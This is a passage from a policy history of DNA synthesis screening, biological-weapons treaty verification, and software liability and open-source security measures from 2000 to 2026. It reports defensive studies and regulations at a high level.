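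Some people took part in both the treaty debate and the debate over voluntary controls. Tucker had argued for a protocol with declarations and on-site inspections like those of the chemical weapons treaty. By 2010 he was recommending industry self-regulation for synthetic DNA, because he thought a treaty would take years to negotiate and be hard to update. In 2010 Piers Millett, an official in the Convention's small UN support unit, joined the committee that reviewed the safety of projects in Rettberg's student competition. By contrast, Edward Hammond, a campaigner against biological weapons, was a press contact for the 2006 open letter against self-governance.

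The companies that screen DNA orders cannot have caused the protocol's failure, because their industry barely existed in July 2001. The shift in attention to terrorism may still have made it easier to leave the protocol alone, since governments could present their work on terrorism as progress against biological weapons. Neither inspections nor DNA screening would have been much use against the anthrax letters. The protocol would have required the United States to declare the laboratory where the man the FBI blamed worked, but visiting inspectors would not have been looking for one employee misusing a flask of anthrax, and he did not need to order any DNA.

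## DNA synthesis screening from voluntary practice towards law, 2010–2026

At the end of 2010, the largest suppliers of made-to-order DNA were screening their orders under an industry protocol, and the US government had published voluntary guidance. The government imposed no screening conditions for more than thirteen years after that.

The checks have changed less than the rules about them. Suppliers still match orders against databases of dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. Software can't settle every match, because dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives, so doubtful cases still go to a trained person. The same overlap can complicate legal definitions. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus, but defined the virus so loosely that the ban arguably covered the strain used in smallpox vaccine, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026)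 recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The human reviewer's time is the expensive part of screening. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study in which checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so a human check can cost as much as a fifth of the order's price. In 2009 suppliers could say that screening was a trivial expense, but that became less true as DNA became cheaper.

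### Tools that companies share

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), formed by the biggest suppliers in 2009, has revised its screening protocol several times. The 2017 version relied on a shared database of regulated pathogens, which the group promised to update every year. Members also agreed to supply DNA from those pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories doing legitimate research. Outside the consortium, two free screening tools became available for companies that could not afford to build their own.

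SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, lets a DNA supplier check an order against a list of the most dangerous sequences without either side seeing the other's data. Customers don't want to reveal their designs, which may be commercially valuable, and nobody wants to publish the list.

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and turns each one into a number, *h*. It disguises the number by raising it to a random secret power *r*, in the same kind of arithmetic that Diffie–Hellman uses.
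2. Several independent servers each hold part of a secret key, *k*. Together they raise the disguised number to the power *k* without learning what it stands for.
3. The supplier's computer removes its own disguise, which leaves *h* to the power *k*. No one could have computed this without the servers.
4. The database holds only numbers that went through the same process, so a dangerous piece produces an identical number and the system flags the order.

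Someone who stole the database would have only meaningless numbers. The key is split between servers, much as the Clipper chip's keys were split between two agencies, but here the split prevents everyone, including the operators, from reading the data.

The Common Mechanism is open-source screening software that a company can run on its own computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the World Economic Forum called for it in 2020, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit that started work in 2024, now maintains it. Its developers wanted a common baseline because companies had been compiling separate lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer whom one supplier turned away might succeed with another. But they wrote in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that suppliers would need further incentives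 to adopt any tool, particularly outside the United States.

Free screening tools still need a definition of which sequences are dangerous. According to IFP, industry had asked governments for an official list for nearly two decades, but no government had produced one that was detailed enough. In 2024 suppliers, software developers and scientists formed another voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

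Estimates of how much of the market is screened depend on whether one counts sales or suppliers. An older estimate by Jaime Yassif of NTI gave IGSC members about 80 per cent of global sales, which suggested that roughly one order in five went unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had screening that outsiders could identify. Both figures can be right, because a few large companies take most of the orders, the longer list probably includes many small makers of short DNA, and some firms may screen without advertising it. The sales figure better reflects what ordinary customers experience, but the supplier count matters more when the concern is someone looking for a supplier that doesn't check.

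### Two tests of the system

In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including most of the consortium members in the sample.

The result was bad for the industry, but it has limitations. The researchers had tried to make their orders hard to recognise, so they were testing screening against a skilled opponent. Suppliers that shipped may have checked the customer and found no cause for concern. The team included Kevin Esvelt, a co-founder of SecureDNA, who had an interest in showing that existing tools fell short. No one tested whether a person without advanced training could have used the DNA.

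IFP acknowledges a heated argument over the method of a published test of this kind, but adds that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion. IFP's writers worked on one of those studies and reviewed the evidence from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. They say that keeping the results private avoids showing attackers where the weaknesses are. That is a good reason, but it means other readers have to trust their account of the results.

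The second test was of the screening software. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, changing their sequences while trying to preserve their function. They generated more than 70,000 variants on a computer and ran them through four screening programs, which reliably caught the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The team told the programs' developers before publishing. After the software was repaired, the programs flagged, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to still work.

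Nobody made any of the harmful variants, so the study could not show how many would have worked. IFP reports that when researchers tried similar redesigns on a few harmless proteins, the redesigned proteins did not reliably keep their function. The threat in 2025 was therefore smaller than the number of missed variants suggests. The 97 per cent figure also applies to the AI tools of about 2023 and is weak evidence about later ones.

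This episode shows how well voluntary cooperation can work. Competing developers repaired a shared weakness before the public heard of it, and a regulator would have struggled to arrange that as quickly. The researchers also agreed to let IBBIS decide who could see the sensitive data. But no rule required DNA companies to install the improved software, or to use any screening software.

In June 2026 the IFP guide treated defending against AI redesign as less urgent than getting more suppliers to screen, since an attacker does not need AI to get past a company that does not screen. By November Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) were more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, they reported that AI agents and new ways of assembling genomes had forced changes to their strategy. They still back screening, but say they would give it a lower priority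 if it stopped working well enough.

### The slow move into American policy

Proposals to make screening compulsory are almost as old as screening itself. The advisory board that recommended screening in 2006 also proposed a rule limiting federal money to customers of compliant suppliers. Officials settled for voluntary guidance, partly because it needed no new regulator. In October 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were following the guidance. It also recommended the same funding rule, because federally funded researchers made up such a large share of American customers that few suppliers could afford to lose them.

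A review of the guidance began in 2018, the year Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that many had thought too large to make. The review lapsed, restarted in 2020 and ended in October 2023 with new guidance. This was still voluntary, but it covered much shorter sequences as well as benchtop synthesisers, the machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

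The government and the consortium borrowed from each other. The 2023 guidance adopted the consortium's term "bona fide" for customers who may buy risky sequences. In September 2024 the consortium rewrote its protocol to fit the guidance. It kept one stricter rule, which required members to store screening records for eight years instead of the government's three.

The first binding condition on screening came from concern about AI. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy from suppliers that screen. The White House published a framework for this in April 2024 and revised it in September. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The draft had covered any sequence found uniquely in a regulated germ, but after comments from interested groups, officials narrowed the final version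 to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This spared suppliers and customers many pointless queries, but it made screening depend on what scientists already knew about each gene.

The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, with a stricter stage in October 2026. But President Trump had withdrawn the AI order in January 2025, before the agencies had produced the technical standards and tests it called for. On 5 May a new order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It also asked for a way to cover research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The 90 days became 18 months. Hardly anyone in either party opposed screening, but the policy stalled for that time because its legal basis had been an order about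 AI.

The short-lived framework still changed behaviour, even abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants.

The replacement, published on 5 November 2026, applies to the same researchers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the main change as a move away from relying on suppliers' own declarations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of risky sequences and test the screening programs. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a program that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, as consortium members already did.

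According to NTI, a researcher who breaches the policy can lose all federal funding for up to five years, one person's breach can count against a whole university, and false statements can lead to liability under the law on defrauding the government. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified program has approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王 reports that several biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy, who helped organise the Berkeley declaration of 2006 and is now at Stanford, called verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds. Esvelt thought the length cutoff left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the many benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt, since the policy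 only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

### Bills, proposals and what firms wanted

A president can change an executive policy as easily as Trump changed Biden's, and this one applies only to people with federal funding. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 29 January 2026. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has its own bipartisan bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in 2027. Neither had passed by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January.

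Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three in the twelve years from 2006 to 2018. The total overstates what Congress achieved, since it includes letters, reports and bills that never became law.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it took from voluntary practice | Did firms seek it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2023 | Voluntary; the 2026 policy will replace parts of it | Both checks, and the consortium's "bona fide" test for customers | Many commenters wanted clearer rules and an official list |
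| US framework, 2024 | Replaced | Both checks, on the supplier's own word | Large suppliers such as Twist and Ginkgo endorsed bills along the same lines |
| US policy, November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Both checks and eight-year records, now with outside testing | Leading suppliers wanted a rule for the whole market |
| Senate and House bills, 2026 | Not passed | Both checks, for every supplier | Yes, publicly |
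| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Both checks, with audits and fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Little public evidence |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Voluntary; the government plans a mandate | Both checks, largely as in the American guidance | Little public evidence |

The European proposal goes furthest, because it would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. It is part of a proposed law that would otherwise mostly loosen the rules on biotechnology. Markus Fischer's old prediction that legislation would follow the IASB code is only weak evidence that European firms lobbied for the proposal.

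Britain's guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers to verify every customer and update the information every 18 months, but it carries no penalties. IFP reports that the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025, and cites analyses by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that put the benefit at £3.50 for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an engineered pandemic, and nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA. A New Zealand bill that includes screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has more suppliers than any other country and no national policy, although large firms such as BGI belong to the consortium.

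American suppliers wanted some form of regulation from early on. The founders of their first consortium, in 2006, hoped to prevent another rule as clumsy as the smallpox ban and to have sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. Suppliers were less keen on regulation by individual states. When Maryland considered licensing DNA suppliers in 2021, a state technology association argued for a federal rule instead, because state laws might conflict. The sponsors withdrew the bill, and no federal rule existed at the time. The following year California passed a milder law, which told its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards and to consider using the consortium's criteria. This is a clear case of codification, since the legislature referred to a private group's document.

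By 2026 DNA synthesis companies were publicly asking for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA companies, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The letter, which GEN reprinted, refers to the safeguards that the industry consortium adopted in 2009. The signatories from AI companies had an additional reason to sign, because critics worry that their products could help people design pathogens. Screening adds a check at a later stage, which other companies run and pay for.

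### Can companies keep doing this alone?

In a March 2026 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dirk van der Kley of the Australian National University called the reliance on private companies to screen DNA orders "not sustainable". He argued that their shrinking margins discourage manual checks, that they lack the information about people that governments hold, and that they have a conflict of interest because the customers they investigate also pay them. He wants governments to run a shared service that verifies customers and a database of orders across suppliers.

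IFP's explanation is economic. A supplier pays the full cost of screening, but the benefit goes to everyone who avoids a pandemic. Fear of blame is also a weak motive, because investigators might never learn which supplier made a misused gene. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an insider at a DNA company warned that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

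IFP disagrees with that warning. Its authors built a model of an attacker who approaches suppliers in turn, and found that partial coverage can still do a lot, provided it is high enough. A stripped-down version of the arithmetic shows why. Suppose a share *c* of suppliers screen, each of which catches a dangerous order with probability *e*, and the attacker picks suppliers at random. One attempt fails with probability *ce*. If a failed attempt has no consequences, the attacker simply tries again and eventually succeeds. But suppose each failure ends the plot with probability *s*, because the police arrive or the attacker loses heart. The overall chance of success is then

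(1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *s*)).

With *e* at 90 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 90 per cent of the time when a fifth of suppliers screen, 71 per cent when half do, and 44 per cent when four-fifths do. Each extra supplier adds more protection than the last. Under the formula, refusing orders gives little protection unless somebody reports them, and reporting is the part of the job that companies are worst placed to do alone. IFP's full model allows for attackers who find out which suppliers don't screen, so it shows almost no benefit at low coverage and a rapid improvement above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP aims for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and concludes that voluntary recruitment will not achieve this.

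These numbers come from assumptions about behaviour that nobody has observed, and the comparison with LoJack doesn't quite fit them. LoJack, a hidden radio tracker, reduced car theft in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so one tracked car can expose a whole gang, whereas someone planning an attack might need to succeed only once. The comparison is better evidence for keeping secret which providers screen than for any particular level of coverage.

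The American policy conflicts with IFP's advice on secrecy. The guide warns that a public list of suppliers that screen also shows attackers which ones to avoid. Under the 2026 policy, the health department will publish such a list because grant holders need to know which suppliers they may use. A law covering the whole market would mostly solve this problem, since an attacker would have to assume that any supplier might be screening.

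The argument for the voluntary years is that they made these laws possible. IFP says they showed that screening works on an industrial scale and that responsible firms would accept it. Christine Wormuth of NTI says a mandate "would build on what already works". The 2026 policy supports this argument, since NIST will test programs that mostly exist already, and officials did not have to invent the record-keeping period or the idea of referring doubtful orders to the FBI.

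But voluntary screening probably also contributed to the delay. In 2010 Gronvall welcomed the government's guidance as cheap and adaptable, and argued that officials should resist calls for stricter rules. By 2021 she was testifying in favour of Maryland's compulsory scheme. In between, official guidance and widespread compliance gave Congress little reason to act, even though the advisory board had recommended a mandate at the start.

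The delay also had causes other than displacement. A National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, so a strict law passed then might have fixed a poor standard in place. There was also no disaster involving synthetic DNA, and legislators seldom hurry to prevent something that has never happened. These reasons explain a delay of some years better than one of nearly two decades. The funding rule required only a condition in grant contracts, not a scientific breakthrough, and the 2015 report had explained why it would work. Voluntary practice most likely improved the eventual rule and delayed it.

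### Verification returns to the Convention

While governments were turning screening into national policy, members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to the question of how to strengthen the treaty, which they had failed to agree on in 2001. At their review conference in December 2022 they created a working group to consider measures, including binding ones, on seven topics ranging from scientific advances to compliance and verification. In December 2024 the group came close to proposing two new bodies, one to follow developments in science and another to organise help between members, but it decides by consensus and not every member agreed. By the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a verification system either.

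In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the earlier talks. The speech did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly help with some of the methods that experts studied in the early 1990s, such as searching scientific journals and satellite photographs for activity that doesn't match a government's declarations. But the Convention doesn't require declarations about most of the relevant sites, and better analysis would not settle what a government intends to do with the bacteria it holds.

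Screening might be easier to bring under the treaty. In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues argue that it already belongs there. The ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a virus made with a DNA printer as well as one taken from a sick animal. Members have promised not to transfer such agents to anyone for use as weapons, and to take any necessary measures at home to prevent others from making them. Screening is also compatible with the treaty's protection of peaceful research, because it lets almost all legitimate orders through. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that governments ought to adopt screening.

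The first half of the argument is strong. The second is weaker, because a duty to take necessary measures lets each government decide what is necessary, and most have not chosen screening. Two of the chapter's authors also worked at IBBIS, which develops screening tools. One of them, Piers Millett, had been an official in the Convention's support unit, which makes him one of the few people in this history who moved from treaty work to screening tools.

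The chapter recommends that members formally recognise screening as consistent with the Convention, set up a forum to develop good practice, and align their export controls and domestic rules on synthetic DNA. These steps could be taken without inspectors, a new organisation or a treaty amendment, but they would require consensus, so any single government could block them.

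## Software liability proposals and the growth of open-source security, 2000–2021

DNA suppliers checked their orders partly because they feared lawsuits if a customer misused what they sold, but software companies have had far less reason to fear being sued. When attackers exploit a flaw in a program, its users seldom recover any of their losses from the company that wrote it. Between 2000 and 2021, reformers in the United States and Britain tried several times to change that, without success. Over the same period, programmers and the large companies that relied on their work built institutions and tools to make open-source software more secure.

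### Why software makers rarely pay

The licence is the main obstacle to software liability. A software company usually licenses its program instead of selling it, and the customer clicks to accept the program "as is", with a limit on what the company will owe if it fails. Open-source licences use similar wording. De Programmatica Ipsum's *Fitness for Purpose* quotes the MIT licence, one of the most popular, which excludes "warranty of any kind".

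American courts usually enforce licence terms that limit a software maker's liability. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare its bid for a hospital project in Seattle, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court still upheld the licence, which limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program.

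A customer can try to get around the contract with a tort claim, a lawsuit over a wrong that doesn't depend on any agreement. In most states, though, the economic loss rule blocks such claims when the customer has lost only money. Judges adopted the rule to keep ordinary commercial disputes out of tort law. It makes sense when two large companies have negotiated who carries a risk, but much less when a dentist has clicked "I accept" on a software licence. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council think tank, cites both the rule and licence terms as reasons past claims over insecure software have had little success.

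Even without these barriers, a customer would have to prove that the software company caused the loss, although a criminal did the damage and the customer may have made it easier. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world in about ten minutes and disrupted Bank of America's cash machines, among other systems. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. A court would have had to divide the blame among Microsoft, the worm's unknown author and the customers who hadn't installed the fix, some of whom had a reasonable excuse because a hurried update can break a working system.

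### One breach, two kinds of lawsuit

Suppose a clinic pays $6,000 a year for a billing program. A programmer left out a password check on one page, so anyone who finds that page can get in. The vendor publishes a fix on 1 March, but the clinic doesn't install it. On 1 April a gang copies the patient records and locks the clinic's files, which costs the clinic $400,000 in lost income, repairs and letters to patients.

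To win a negligence claim, the clinic has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty (perhaps by skipping a test that competent firms run), and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The missing password check is good evidence of carelessness, but a jury might put 60 per cent of the blame on the clinic for ignoring the fix. Some states would then cut the damages to $160,000, while many others would award nothing to a customer who was mostly at fault. In most states the claim would probably fail before that, because the loss is purely financial. The clinic would then have to rely on its contract, which might entitle it to a refund of $6,000.

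In a product liability claim, the clinic doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That is easier to prove, because the program would clearly have been safer with a password check. But the clinic first has to persuade the court that a licensed program is a "product", which courts have often doubted, and then it faces the economic loss rule again.

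The outcome changes if the same flaw is in a drug pump's software and an intruder alters the dose. The injured patient never accepted the licence, her injury isn't an economic loss, and a pump is clearly a product, so she could sue on either ground. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2009), a free-market think tank, described the same division, with contracts covering lost money and general product law covering injury and damaged property. Opponents of reform relied on this division, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2004) argued that software developers were not working in a "liability-free zone". This is true of the pump, but most breaches are more like the one at the clinic.

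### Proposals that went nowhere

In January 2002 the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* advised policymakers to consider laws that would make software vendors and system operators more liable for breaches. The Council reasoned that security is worth nothing to a company until somebody attacks, and that much of the benefit then goes to others. A firm that stops criminals from hijacking its computers to attack someone else, for example, gains almost nothing. Government buying power hadn't solved the problem either. Federal agencies had once demanded secure systems, but after manufacturers built them, the agencies bought faster and less secure ones. The liability recommendation came from a 1991 Council report.

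In the same month, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company soon stopped work on Windows for several weeks to train its programmers. eWeek's *Security* discussed the two events together and compared Gates's change of heart to a religious conversion. Microsoft, the company a liability law would have hurt most, made these improvements voluntarily.

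The cryptographer Bruce Schneier became the best-known advocate of software liability. He argued that insecure software was cheap for its makers because other people paid for the consequences, and that customers couldn't identify secure products well enough to reward them. If vendors were liable, he expected them to buy insurance and insurers to charge careless companies more. He wanted vendors to bear only part of the cost. In 2005 Howard Schmidt, a former White House adviser on computer security, suggested holding programmers personally accountable, and Schneier replied that customers should sue the company instead.

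Congress showed more interest in limiting lawsuits. In 1999 it restricted claims over the year-2000 date bug. A model state law approved that year would have made software licences easier to enforce, but only Virginia and Maryland passed it, and a few states passed laws to protect their residents from it. In 2003 Representative Adam Putnam drafted a bill to make public companies report on audits of their computer security. After business groups objected, he held it back and asked them to suggest voluntary alternatives. This is a fairly clear case of displacement, although the bill was aimed at companies that used software, not those that made it. In 2012 the sponsors of a Senate bill on protecting power grids and similar systems made its security standards voluntary and offered companies that met them some protection from lawsuits. The bill still fell eight votes short of the 60 it needed.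 None of these bills would have made software makers pay for insecure products, an idea confined mostly to reports, speeches and law reviews.

Liability had more official support in Britain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK should introduce data breach notification law, say Lords*, a House of Lords committee recommended a European law in August 2007 that would hold vendors responsible for damage from security flaws "notwithstanding end user licensing agreements". Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist who advised the committee, wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2007) that its members had asked almost every witness who should be responsible for people's security online.

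The UK government rejected nearly all of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's recommendations, as Clayton complained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Government ignores Personal Internet Security*. On liability, *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the House of Lords* (2007) acknowledged arguments on both sides and left the matter to a European review of consumer law. In May 2008 the minister Baroness Vadera told the committee that the review was unlikely to address liability. The committee wrote in *Personal Internet Security* (2008) that it was disappointed but not surprised, since a British expert accredited to the review had heard of no discussion of the subject.

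### Geer's choice for software companies

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who helped write the free operating system FreeBSD, proposed a more detailed plan in *The Software Industry is the Problem* (Communications of the ACM, 2011). Dan Geer, a security specialist at In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital firm, presented it to a wider audience at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014. Kill Screen reproduces the speech.

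The plan leaves deliberate damage to the criminal law and gives software companies a choice. A company owes at most a refund if it hands over its complete source code, in a form that customers can turn into a working program, and lets them disable any part they don't trust. Otherwise, it is liable for whatever damage its software causes in normal use. Companies would have up to five years to adapt. Open-source developers already meet the terms of the first option, so their position wouldn't change.

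Under this plan the clinic's billing company could keep its code secret and risk paying the $400,000, or hand over the code and risk paying $6,000. Having the code might do the clinic little good, because it has no one who could spot a missing password check, and the licence could still require it to keep the code confidential. A bank with its own programmers would gain much more. The plan also leaves courts to decide what counts as normal use, so the two sides could still argue about the fix the clinic ignored.

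Schneier, in *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal*, called Kamp's version worth thinking about. David Wheeler, a specialist in open-source security, discussed Geer's speech on a security mailing list in October 2014. He agreed the current system could be better, but thought that without broad agreement on what counts as unacceptable software, liability would mainly enrich lawyers.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has also argued that liability would stifle innovation, according to The Record. Security companies told British MPs that customers may cause breaches by setting up products badly or not maintaining them, as ITPro's *"Don't hold us liable for breaches", industry tells MPs* reported. The customer's part in a breach is a good reason to divide the damages, as a jury might in the clinic's negligence claim, but not to rule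 out claims altogether.

Reformers also disagreed among themselves. DFRLab surveyed 123 articles and other writings on software liability, published between 1967 and 2023. Of the 86 that discussed both product liability and negligence, only seven supported both, and neither approach became dominant over time. Only nine mentioned open-source software, and none of those supported making its developers liable.

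*Linux Guru Argues Against Security Liability* (Webster, 2007) reports that in January 2007 Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, told the Lords committee that neither open-source nor commercial programmers should be liable for the security of their code. Cox thought Microsoft had a moral duty to make its products secure, but not a legal one. He also objected that programmers who share code are collectively responsible for it, so there might be no way to enforce liability, according to LWN's *Linux guru argues against security liability*.

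### Heartbleed and the money behind OpenSSL

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites and Android phones used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim the message was 64,000 characters long, and receive thousands of characters from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private key. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted sites.

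Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in a post that Zeus News reprinted. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and most income came from consulting. Only one team member, Stephen Henson, had no other job. Customers paid for features they wanted, and very rarely for reviewing or tidying existing code. The team was also short of time, with about $100,000 of signed contracts waiting for someone to do the work. In the week after the news broke, some 200 people donated a total of about $9,000. Marquess thought the large companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL should pay instead, and that it needed at least six full-time developers.

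The companies responded within weeks. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative with twelve companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to IAPP. Five more joined in May, and funding reached $5.4 million (Internet News, 2014). The Linux Foundation (2014) said the first grants would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and support two other widely used projects.

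OpenSSL improved a great deal. Walden found that by the end of 2016 monthly changes to the code had tripled, the code was simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. People reported 110 vulnerabilities in the five years after Heartbleed, compared with 66 in the previous sixteen. Walden takes the increase as a sign of health, because a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody is looking. The study covers one project with no comparison group, and Heartbleed brought volunteers and publicity as well as money, so it can't show how much the Initiative achieved alone.

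### Automatic testing, signing and build levels

Human reviewers had missed Heartbleed for two years. Fuzzing can find such flaws automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones make it crash or read memory it shouldn't. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes important open-source projects continuously and for free. By June 2021 it had found more than 30,000 bugs in about 500 projects, though many of them had no effect on security.

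In August 2020 the Linux Foundation brought the Initiative's work and a similar industry group together in the Open Source Security Foundation, whose founding members included Google, Microsoft and IBM. By October 2021 members had committed $10 million a year.

Testing a program doesn't protect users if somebody replaces it before it reaches them. Developers could sign their software with PGP, but they had to protect a private key for years, and few users checked the signatures. Sigstore, which the Linux Foundation announced in March 2021, lets developers sign without a long-lived key.

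1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address, and Sigstore's software creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The developer's computer signs the program with the private key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly alter.
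5. The user's computer checks the signature, the account name and the log entry, which shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

By October 2022 the log held more than four million signatures. A signature shows which account approved a program, but not whether the program is safe, and an attacker who takes over the account can sign too.

Signing also fails to protect users if an attacker alters the software before it is signed. In 2020 spies broke into the system that the American software company SolarWinds used to turn source code into finished programs. They added a back door to an update, SolarWinds signed it as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In June 2021 Google proposed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security levels for the build process. The levels depend on provenance, a record of which source code and which build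 system produced a program.

| Level in the 2021 proposal | What the developer must do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automate the build and publish its provenance | Mistakes, and confusion about where a program came from |
| 2 | Use a hosted build service that signs the provenance | Changes to the program after the build |
| 3 | Use a build service that isolates each build and protects its signing keys | Tampering during the build |
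| 4 | Have two people review every change, and declare everything the build uses in advance | One dishonest or hacked developer |

With SLSA, a user can refuse any program whose provenance doesn't match the expected source and build service. Google had used a similar system internally for years, but in 2021 SLSA was too new to have its own outcome figures.

### What moved the builders

The Initiative's founding statement, the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014), cites Heartbleed and the industry's growing dependence on shared code as the companies' reasons, and doesn't mention liability. Some companies may have hoped to avoid regulation without saying so, but they also had a clear interest in repairing software that their own products used.

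Kamp comes closest to someone who moved from reform to building. His article after Heartbleed in Communications of the ACM, *Quality Software Costs Money*, urges companies to pay open-source maintainers and doesn't mention his liability plan. But he wanted both funding and liability throughout. He had been raising money for open-source work since 2004, when 187 donors paid him to work on FreeBSD for six months, and after the article he again called for "real product liability for software" in ACM Queue. Schneier also joined the Initiative's advisory board, where he sat with Cox, who had opposed liability before the Lords. Most of the other builders were programmers and company engineers who had never campaigned for a liability law.

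At least one voluntary scheme resembled liability. According to *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), Jeremiah Grossman of the security company WhiteHat announced at Black Hat in 2014, the conference where Geer spoke, that the company would pay up to $250,000 towards the costs of customers who were hacked. Companies can choose the terms of such warranties, and careless companies are the least likely to offer them.

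The Initiative can't have caused the early failures of liability reform, which came years before it. It may have made a law seem less urgent afterwards, but reformers already had little momentum in Congress. Voluntary funding also remained patchy. Kamp reported that only one of the big corporations that relied on Varnish, his program for speeding up websites, had helped to pay for it. Log4j, in which researchers found a severe flaw in December 2021, was also the work of a few volunteers.

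## The return of software security rules, 2021–2026

In December 2020 the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to a back door that spies had hidden in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which used the back door to get further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

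Congress had shown no interest in making software companies pay for insecure products. But the federal government buys a great deal of software, and a president can change its purchasing terms without congressional approval. On 12 May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to set security conditions for their suppliers.

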